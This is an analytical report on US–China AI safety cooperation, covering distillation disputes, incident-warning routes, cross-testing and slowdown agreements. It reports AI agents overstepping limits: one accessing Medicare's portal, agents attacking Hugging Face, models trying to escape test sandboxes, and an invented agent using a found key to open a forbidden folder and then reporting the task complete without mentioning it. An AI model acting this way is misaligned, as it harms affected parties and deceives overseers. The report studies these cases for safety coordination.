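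On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would also use the Forum to detect and report distillation by Chinese developers, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The brief is from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that wants the government to help companies share more of this information. According to the brief, antitrust concerns will probably limit what the three companies exchange.

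The March 2025 agreement already covered threats from people trying to gain unauthorised access, so the April decision didn't change its purpose much, but it did change what joining the Forum would mean for a Chinese developer. DeepSeek was never a likely member, and it would now be joining a group that exchanges information on how to keep it out of members' models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership but hasn't said which ones. Members can presumably still send their own findings to a Chinese company, but not what another member told them in confidence.

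### How much copying has there been?

Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft accused it of copying. Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026, when it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, but didn't name a culprit.

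The US government made the same accusation in a White House memorandum of 23 April. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further on 8 September, issuing a joint advisory against the six Chinese companies. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models.

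| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count (February 2026) | What the US agencies allege (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Copied from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024, for its V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Used Claude and Gemini models for M2, and tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product |
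| Alibaba | Not named | Used Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and agents |
| StepFun | Not named | Used Claude and GPT-5 models for coding and agents, through pooled employee accounts |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Not named | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning |

Anthropic counted the exchanges from its own records. It linked them to the three companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms that had seen the same activity. It didn't publish logs that an outsider could check, and nobody independent seems to have audited the count. Beyond its lost revenue, Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls on chips. It argues that China's rapid progress is no evidence against those controls, since much of that progress came from copying.

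The advisory is only partly independent confirmation. It repeats, for example, Anthropic's observation that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But it names three companies that Anthropic had not, so the agencies must have had other information. SecureWorld found that the agencies presented no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying.

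The charge against DeepSeek is the best known, but Anthropic's number for it is the smallest. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. CNAS argues that even a third of this would far exceed the 6.4 billion tokens thought to have been used in one stage of R1's training. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, they came to between 1 and 4 billion tokens, fewer than that stage is thought to have used. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies, or from Anthropic without being noticed.

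The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. But most of the American models they list, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and every Claude model on the list, came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024. Copying from these models could have improved later versions, but it can't explain the first version's low cost. To argue that copying made the first version cheap, the agencies would have to rely on the earlier GPT-4 models.

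It is even harder to tell how much copying has helped Chinese developers overall. CNAS is sure the threat is serious, but it concedes that measuring the effect directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no analyst has. Several Chinese companies probably obtained a lot of output in breach of the rules, but the published evidence doesn't show that their models would be poor without it.

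### China's answer

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation on 9 September, in a statement translated in The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and said that American companies, by their own account, extensively distil Chinese models. The ministry called the advisory an attempt to protect an American monopoly. It said that security agencies were serving the interests of a few companies and that "broad geographical restrictions" in user agreements were keeping competitors out.

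Some of this argument is persuasive. Because of its nationality, a Chinese developer can't lawfully buy access to Claude, so any use puts it in breach, even if it copies nothing. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation also covers only copying for a foreign adversary, so it would exclude an American start-up that used thousands of fake accounts to train a model on Claude's answers. And the agencies did ask competing American companies to pool information for their common defence, which is unusual for a government that wants more competition.

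The comparison with American use of Chinese models is weaker. Chinese developers publish the weights of those models so that others can build on them, and downloading them doesn't require a false name. The ministry also didn't answer the specific allegations about accounts and resellers. The monopoly charge fits advanced chips better than models, since American controls decide who can buy those chips. Several American developers compete with each other on models, and their customers can already choose cheap Chinese ones.

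The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but it also offered to discuss AI risks. The dispute didn't stop the official talks. Trump and Xi's governments announced their incident channel 17 days after the advisory. They seem to have left distillation for later. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that future meetings could address it.

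### Do copied models lose their safeguards?

The American argument most relevant to safety is that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Meserole made much the same argument to Congress. Publishing a copy's weights would then make those abilities permanently available.

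This is plausible because someone who wants a model that writes good code will collect thousands of Claude's answers about code, and few or none in which it refuses to help with a weapon. Some of the protection also comes from outside the model, from programs that screen requests and staff who close suspicious accounts, and copying Claude's answers does not transfer it.

However, the new developer can add its own safety training and screening, as it would have to for a model built entirely from its own data. Users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, copied or not. The danger therefore comes mainly from a capable model with weak protections, and copying is one way to build such a model sooner. Neither Anthropic nor Meserole cites a test that compares the safeguards of copied models with those of similar models built without copying. Such a test would be difficult because outsiders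 rarely know what a model was trained on.

If American developers believe this argument, they have a reason to help the companies they accuse. Suppose Anthropic is right that Moonshot AI has acquired some of Claude's skills without its safeguards. Everyone would be safer if Moonshot AI learned how to train its model to refuse dangerous requests. The objection is that helping Moonshot AI would reward copying and save it the cost of safety work, after it had already saved much of the cost of research. Anthropic could reduce that problem by publishing the method, though it would lose any advantage the method gave it over OpenAI.

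### Banning Chinese users while asking for China's help

Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. It gives national security as the reason and has also mentioned legal and regulatory risks, according to The Hacker News (2026). Alibaba therefore couldn't get around the ban by having a subsidiary in Singapore run the tests. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricts access in China.

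Both companies say that the United States must protect its lead in AI and call for cooperation with China on safety. In an essay of 12 September, Amodei argued that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping the controls on advanced chips. He also wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by criticising "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

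The two positions are compatible because access to Claude gives a Chinese company answers to train on, while a description of a flaw in a test environment does not. Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers in a very large market because of the bans. This is some evidence that the bans are more than an excuse, although they also protect both companies from competitors.

In practice, though, the positions interfere with each other. Amodei wants common testing standards, but Chinese engineers can't try a common test on Claude without access to it. Anthropic also says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that details in other requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. An Anthropic engineer who wanted to discuss a flaw with either company might have to call one of these people.

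Another difficulty with Amodei's version is that it asks China to help slow AI down while American policy keeps China behind. A Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that it would be giving up more. Shortly before the presidents met in September, Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state media, wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules also worked on its own companies. This condition suits a country that is not eager to accept limits, but American developers could help meet it by letting outsiders from China check their claims.

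OpenAI's October meeting with Concordia AI shows that an American developer can keep its restrictions and still talk to Chinese safety experts. However, Concordia AI doesn't compete with OpenAI and didn't need access to a model to give a briefing. No American developer is publicly known to have exchanged unpublished safety findings with any of the six accused companies, before or after the accusations. The dispute therefore probably hasn't ended much cooperation, but it gives both sides a reason not to start any.

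### Who can test whose models?

An American developer can download an open-weight model from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI and test it indefinitely. The developer can examine the model's internals, or remove the safeguards to see how the model behaves without them. It doesn't need its own computers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Chinese open-weight models on their clouds. A Chinese developer that wants to test Claude or a closed GPT model needs permission from the company that runs it, and even then would see only the model's answers.

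A Chinese company could test Claude through a reseller, but it would be doing what Anthropic accuses it of. If Moonshot AI found a simple way to make Claude assist with a cyberattack, it ought to tell Anthropic, which would want to know. But by reporting the problem, Moonshot AI would in effect admit that it had used Claude without permission, so its lawyers would probably advise against it.

This imbalance gives the American side less reason to cooperate. American developers can learn a lot about Chinese models without asking anyone, while Chinese developers have to rely on what American companies and their chosen testers publish. Chinese officials are worried about these closed models. In September Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, singled out Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as possible tools for attacking the country's critical infrastructure. Chinese developers are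 well qualified to test those models' safeguards, but the rules forbid it.

Testing an open-weight model can't reveal what an unreleased model can do, so an American company would still have to ask about the dangers that an early warning is meant to catch. Some American models are open-weight too, and Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that the United States needed more of them to counter China. Chinese developers could test any such model without permission.

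Instead of querying a closed American model itself, a Chinese developer could send its test to Anthropic or OpenAI, whose staff would run it and return only the scores. The developer wouldn't need an account or receive any answers to train on, and the two governments wouldn't have to settle the dispute over distillation first. But the developer would have to trust the American company to report the scores accurately.

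## How could a safety warning cross the border and be believed?

A warning requires less trust than a test score. If an American developer tells a Chinese competitor that agents sometimes use access keys they happen to find, the competitor can look for this in its own agents, even if it distrusts the sender. It can't easily check an assurance, such as a claim that the American company has fixed its own agent. But the warning first has to reach an engineer who can act on it.

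### Four routes for a warning

| Route | Who learns what | Likely speed | What may be missing | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company to company | The competitor's safety team learns whatever the sender chooses to share | Hours, if the sender knows whom to call | Trade secrets, exact steps, anything export law controls | Either company's lawyers, either government |
| Industry association | All members get the same notice; outsiders get it only if the members agree | Days | The finder's name, anything a member shared in confidence | The member that found the flaw, the association's lawyers |
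| Neutral intermediary | The intermediary sees the details and passes on a summary | Days to weeks, if it checks the finding first | The finder's name, anything the developer may redact | The developer, the intermediary's government, either of the rival governments |
| Governments | Officials in both capitals learn first, then the developers they decide to tell | Hours between officials at best; unknown for companies | Anything secret or embarrassing | Either government, at any step |

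The speeds are guesses, because there is no public record of an unpublished finding passing between an American and a Chinese developer by any of these routes.

Sending a warning directly to the other company involves the fewest people, though lawyers may want to read it first. Four consumers are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. A cautious lawyer may not want engineers writing to competitors at all, even though a message about a flaw is not an agreement to slow down.

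The Frontier Model Forum can already share information about a flaw with its six members. It could also send a notice to a Chinese counterpart such as the AIIA, whose safety commitments most of China's large developers have signed. No American company would have to single out a competitor to help, and the Forum could leave out the name of the member that found the flaw. But China's industry ministry guides the AIIA, so officials would probably read the notice too. Zhipu would be among the recipients, so the notice could not include anything that needs an export licence.

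A neutral intermediary can also conceal the sender's name, and it may be able to check the finding before passing it on. Concordia AI, which briefed OpenAI staff in October, or a research institute would know only what the sender told it. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs a long-standing Track II dialogue with Tsinghua University. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), mutual interest has kept it going through tense periods, even without mutual trust. Such a dialogue seems better suited to agreeing on the form of a notice than to relaying an urgent one. Engineers on both sides might accept a Singaporean body, but Singapore has signed the San Francisco Declaration, and American law treats controlled material that the body forwards to China as a re-export.

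An independent evaluator that has tested the model would know more than any of these, but the developer may limit what the evaluator can disclose. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two anonymous sources who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Neither company has said what an evaluator could tell a Chinese competitor.

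Governments can also block an evaluator's access to models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Britain is a close US ally, so an evaluator that Beijing also accepts would be unlikely to get access sooner than UK AISI.

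The official channel between Washington and Beijing has authority that the other routes lack, but its scope is unclear. The White House and China's State Council announced it in nearly identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, and neither defines an incident. In November Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Azerbaijan's Report news agency, citing the official text of his speech, reported that he said each country would notify the other about incidents involving its own models. If so, the channel might cover an American agent that escapes and does serious damage, but probably not a weakness that American testers find in a Chinese model.

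American officials may also have little to send. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, although some states have passed reporting laws. The accord that American companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require such reports either. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share oversight and none specialises in AI safety, so it is unclear who would assess a technical notice. According to a Nikkei report that Stanciuc cites, the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Such sharing would help, but neither government has announced the plan.

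### How fast have companies reported real incidents?

An OpenAI agent accessed the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI did not find out until August, and it told the Australian government on 10 September.

The other case was an attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage date to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Colville notes that the public therefore heard about the incident from the victim before OpenAI published its own account, and he thinks this would be less likely under China's reporting rules.

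The two cases show two kinds of delay, though not how quickly developers usually report incidents, since both involve the same company. A reporting deadline might have shortened the wait after OpenAI knew about the Medicare access. It would have made no difference before 20 July in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to report. To find out sooner, a developer needs better monitoring of its agents, or a victim who knows whom to contact. A Chinese victim of an American AI agent would currently have to guess which developer to contact, and that company may not accept Chinese customers.

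### What should an incident notice contain?

A short standard form would save time, because the sender's lawyers could approve it before there is anything to report. It needs eight fields, including a date and a contact. In an invented example, the Californian developer finds a second, milder problem. Its office agent is allowed to read only one folder of invoices, but sometimes searches elsewhere when an invoice is missing.

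| Field | What the sender should state | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | The type of system, the tools it can use and whether customers have it | A language-model agent for office work that can read files and run simple programs. Not yet released. |
| Behaviour | What the system did, compared with what it was allowed to do | The agent had permission to read one folder. It used an access key it had found to open a second folder, then reported the task as complete without mentioning this. |
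| Conditions | What sets off the behaviour, and how often it happened in how many attempts | The agent couldn't finish the task with the access it had, and a file within its reach contained a key. 12 of 200 runs. None of 200 runs when no invoice was missing. |
| Severity | The harm done, the harm that is possible and whether it is continuing | No harm: a test with made-up data, now over. In normal use, the agent could expose confidential files. |
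| Remedy | What the sender changed and what the change did not fix | Give the agent its own account, so that other people's keys don't work for it. It still tried a key in 11 of 200 runs, but never got in. |
| Left out | The kinds of detail that the sender is withholding | The exact instructions, the model's name, how the developer trained it and the full test records. |

The number of test runs matters because the behaviour is rare. If the receiver's agent also misbehaves 6 per cent of the time and the receiver's engineers run the test 20 times, there is a 29 per cent chance that they will never see the behaviour (0.94 to the power of 20). They might then conclude that the Americans had made the problem up. With 100 runs, the chance of missing it falls to 0.2 per cent.

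Without the last field, the receiver can't tell whether the sender withheld a detail or never looked for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, recommends that neither country explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in areas such as biology. Its advice concerns talks between governments, but the same limits make sense for a notice between companies. It also recommends that American officials work closely with developers to avoid accidentally revealing trade secrets or national security information.

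The Californian developer could add a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a computer calculates from the full test records. If the developer releases the records later, the receiver can recalculate the code and see whether anyone has altered them since. The technology is ordinary and costs almost nothing, but it can't show that the developer recorded the tests honestly.

A Chinese developer could fill in the same form but might not be allowed to send it, because China's vulnerability rules restrict what it may tell foreigners before publication. The two companies should find out what the rules allow before they rely on warnings from each other.

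### Repeating the test on an open-weight model

The Chinese developer would first test its own agent. If it found nothing, it wouldn't know whether its agent was safe or its test differed from the Californian developer's. The Californian developer could also run the test on an open-weight model and include the result in its warning. The Chinese engineers could then download the same model, use the same settings and see whether they got a similar rate. If they did, they could trust the method and take the result for their own agent more seriously.

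Companies can already find safety problems in a rival country's models by testing them. In August the American start-up Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test environment was meant to be isolated, but Frontier Security had set it up wrongly, and the model could reach some websites. Colville reports that it went straight to GitHub. Moonshot AI had written about the difficulty of controlling its agent but hadn't mentioned this tendency.

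Governments use the method too. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, CAISI (2026) repeated a science test for which DeepSeek had published a score, and got the same result. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 was about as good overall as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

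The difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI included some that DeepSeek hadn't reported, and it fixed its list before seeing any results. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. To combine the tests, CAISI gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

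p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Converted to points, V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better. Checking DeepSeek's published score would have shown it was accurate but left the impression that V4 was closer to the best American models than CAISI found. A receiver should therefore choose some of the tests itself. But DeepSeek can't repeat a test that CAISI keeps secret, so it has to trust an agency of a government that accuses it of copying.

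In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. They published the results on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model in this area, scored 24 per cent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

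The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. This safeguard failure is the most useful finding for Moonshot AI, since the company could fix it before releasing the weights.

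No Chinese reply to these results has become public. On the day they appeared, a foreign ministry spokesman answered the White House's accusation that Moonshot AI had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Gokce (2026) reports in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* that he credited China's progress to its own strength in science and technology. The commerce ministry then accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, but it was responding to threats of sanctions over the alleged copying (The Indian Express, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*). Moonshot AI denied only the copying. A careful safety test published in the same week as a threat of sanctions probably has little chance of getting a technical answer.

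In October Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing data about cyberattacks from its training. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The July test may not have influenced the decision, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement. But anyone with the weights can check the claim of reduced hacking ability by running ExploitBench again. The company's aim is modest if "absolute frontier" includes closed models, because K3 could then have more than doubled its score and still met it.

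### Evaluators and mathematical proofs

Outsiders can't download a closed or unreleased model, so they have to rely on someone with access. Evaluators already do this work. UK AISI has tested American models before release, and Anthropic has chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. No evaluator is publicly known to have the trust of both an American and a Chinese frontier developer.

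Using two evaluators might be easier than agreeing on one. An American and a Chinese organisation could agree on a test, each run it on models from its own country, and exchange methods and scores. Neither would need access to a foreign company's unreleased model. To guard against cheating, both could also test the same open-weight model and compare their results. They would still have to trust each other about the closed models, but a false report would require both the evaluator and the developer to lie.

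In principle, the developer could prove its result without an evaluator. It would publish a fingerprint of the model's weights, then receive the test questions and run the model on them. It would send back the answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. A Chinese engineer could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the fingerprinted model gave those answers.

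Such proofs are still at the research stage for frontier models, because producing one takes far more computing than running the model. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the developer sells the model it fingerprinted, or whether the questions were good. A company that has to warn someone this year will have to rely on repeated tests and evaluators.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

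In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's released models through the public developer interface. Each relaxed some of its external filters so they wouldn't interfere with the tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side. A Claude-based agent staged thousands of conversations with four OpenAI models in unusual invented situations, and Claude also scored the results. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests.

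OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models followed their instructions well when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one jailbreak scenario, the gap disappeared after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Claude models also refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts. OpenAI had based one of its tests on weaknesses in its own models, so it expected Claude to do well on that test. A Chinese developer that receives an American test should therefore consider which models' failures the test was designed to catch, and ask for transcripts as well as scores.

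The companies exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't tested. Anthropic also had no access to the models' private reasoning. Still, both companies said they had learned something, and OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run.

OpenAI and Anthropic then tried to make the arrangement more formal. Early in 2026, their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement for the companies to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* and reports that relay it. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the agreement covered only models already on sale, and that neither company would keep the other's data. Reports disagree about what happened next. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes coverage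 saying that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", while *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) says negotiations were continuing in late September. A source cited by the South Korean broadcaster SBS didn't know whether the companies had concluded the deal before the July incident. Both companies declined to comment, and no second round of results has appeared.

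Ehsan suggests that the companies feared revealing their weaknesses, giving a competitor material to distil, and creating written proof that they knew of a danger. These explanations are his own and are reasonable, but the first two fears also applied in 2025, when the companies went ahead. Perhaps a binding contract made the lawyers more careful, or the models had become too valuable. The agreement wouldn't have covered the OpenAI model in the Hugging Face incident anyway, because that model was unreleased.

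OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same laws, belong to the same association and don't need an export licence to give each other access. If they struggle to repeat a mutual testing exercise that both found useful, an American and a Chinese developer are unlikely to start with one. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed to share unpublished flaws through the Frontier Model Forum, and they can do this without giving anyone access to their models. A safety warning sent across the border would be more like that agreement than like a contract for mutual testing.

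Some of the material for checking a notice is already public. Anthropic has been releasing its tests for other developers to use, including SHADE-Arena, a test for sabotage by agents. In September Alibaba published a comparison of its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Colville reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to look for answers, and that Qwen3.8 tried too, though Alibaba didn't measure how often the attempts succeeded. If each of these companies had a named contact for safety findings, Alibaba could have sent its results to the others before publishing them.

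## Could companies in rival countries agree to slow development?

A developer gives up little by sending a safety warning, but it could lose its place among the leaders by promising to slow down. Few companies would make that promise unless they expected their competitors to slow down too. As of early December 2026, no American developer was publicly known to have discussed a slowdown with a Chinese one. Proposals for a slowdown come almost entirely from Americans, and the best-known plan includes no agreement with Chinese companies.

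### The letter and the essay

On 28 July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the 1,134 signatories at launch included chief executives and chief scientists. The total soon passed 1,200. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of frontier development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they argued no single company or country could control the pace alone.

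In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for a slowdown, though not a halt to training. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought they could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could hijack computers across the internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of that time, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

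His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

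DeepSeek could decide on its own to admit evaluators. But Amodei limits coordination between companies to democracies and leaves coordination with China to governments, so his plan includes no agreement between American and Chinese developers.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the main limits he wants. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance its next frontier models, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would also block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Amodei did not specify the thresholds.

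### Who agreed?

Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support within hours of the September essay. Altman said that OpenAI, too, would let in embedded evaluators. But Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that the three endorsed "variations" of what Amodei wanted, and agreeing that the industry should slow down is easier than agreeing on how much. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hassabis may sincerely want a general slowdown but see no reason for Google to slow down first.

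Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can decide for itself when to wait, but this works only if every company is careful enough.

Donald Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Yet American officials had already held back particular models that year. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its capabilities. The administration seems to object more to a general limit on American companies than to delays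 for particular models.

Chinese officials and state media treated the essay as an attempt to hold China back. The state-run China Daily argued that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But the newspaper also wanted the two countries to cooperate on risks whose consequences neither could manage alone. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the American companies calling for a slowdown were still adding computing power and preparing new models and share offerings. That is a reasonable objection to any company that asks others to slow down before doing so itself.

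No Chinese frontier developer seems to have replied officially. The nearest thing to a reply came from a DeepSeek engineer who worked on the V4.1 models and rejected a slowdown because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, which relays a report by Nikkei Asia. One engineer cannot speak for DeepSeek or its competitors, but Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month that autumn, which gives no sign that they are waiting for an agreement. Moonshot AI decided to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but this limits one dangerous skill and doesn't commit the company to slower development.

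### When would an agreement hold?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two parties would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat.

Suppose the Californian developer and a Chinese competitor each promise to wait 60 days before using any new model for AI research. Let S be the value to a developer if both wait, P the value if both race by skipping the wait, and T the value if it skips the wait undetected while the other keeps its promise. Each developer prefers T to S and S to P. If either detects that the other has cheated, both go back to racing.

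A developer that cheats gets P if the other finds out and T if it doesn't. If the chance of detection is d, cheating is worth dP + (1 − d)T on average. Keeping the promise is worth S, so a developer has no reason to cheat if

d ≥ (T − S) / (T − P)

The values in this illustration are invented:

| How the developer sees its position | T | S | P | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger is serious, so a slowdown is worth a lot | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |
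| The danger is remote, so a slowdown is worth little | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.875 |
| The danger is serious, and the developer's own model could cause the disaster | 7 | 6 | 2 | 0.2 |

If the chance is 0.5, cheating brings 10 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 6, the same as keeping the promise.

What matters to each developer is the chance that its own cheating will be detected. If Chan is right that Chinese companies believe rapidly self-improving AI is a long way off, the Chinese developer would be in the second row. If the Californian developer is in the first, the Americans, as the side more worried about AI, would need to catch seven out of eight Chinese breaches, while the Chinese would need to catch only half of the American ones.

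The difficulty of verifying that rivals have slowed down is a serious objection to a slowdown, and Amodei treats it as one. He told CBS News that the hardest dilemma in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down, according to TRT Haber's *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*.

Outsiders can check some promises more easily than others. Anyone can see whether a company has postponed a release, but the company could keep using the unreleased model to build the next one, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow. Keeping a model out of research for 60 days would address that danger directly, but nobody outside the company could verify it. A limit on computing power falls between these two in how easily outsiders could check it, because a large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity.

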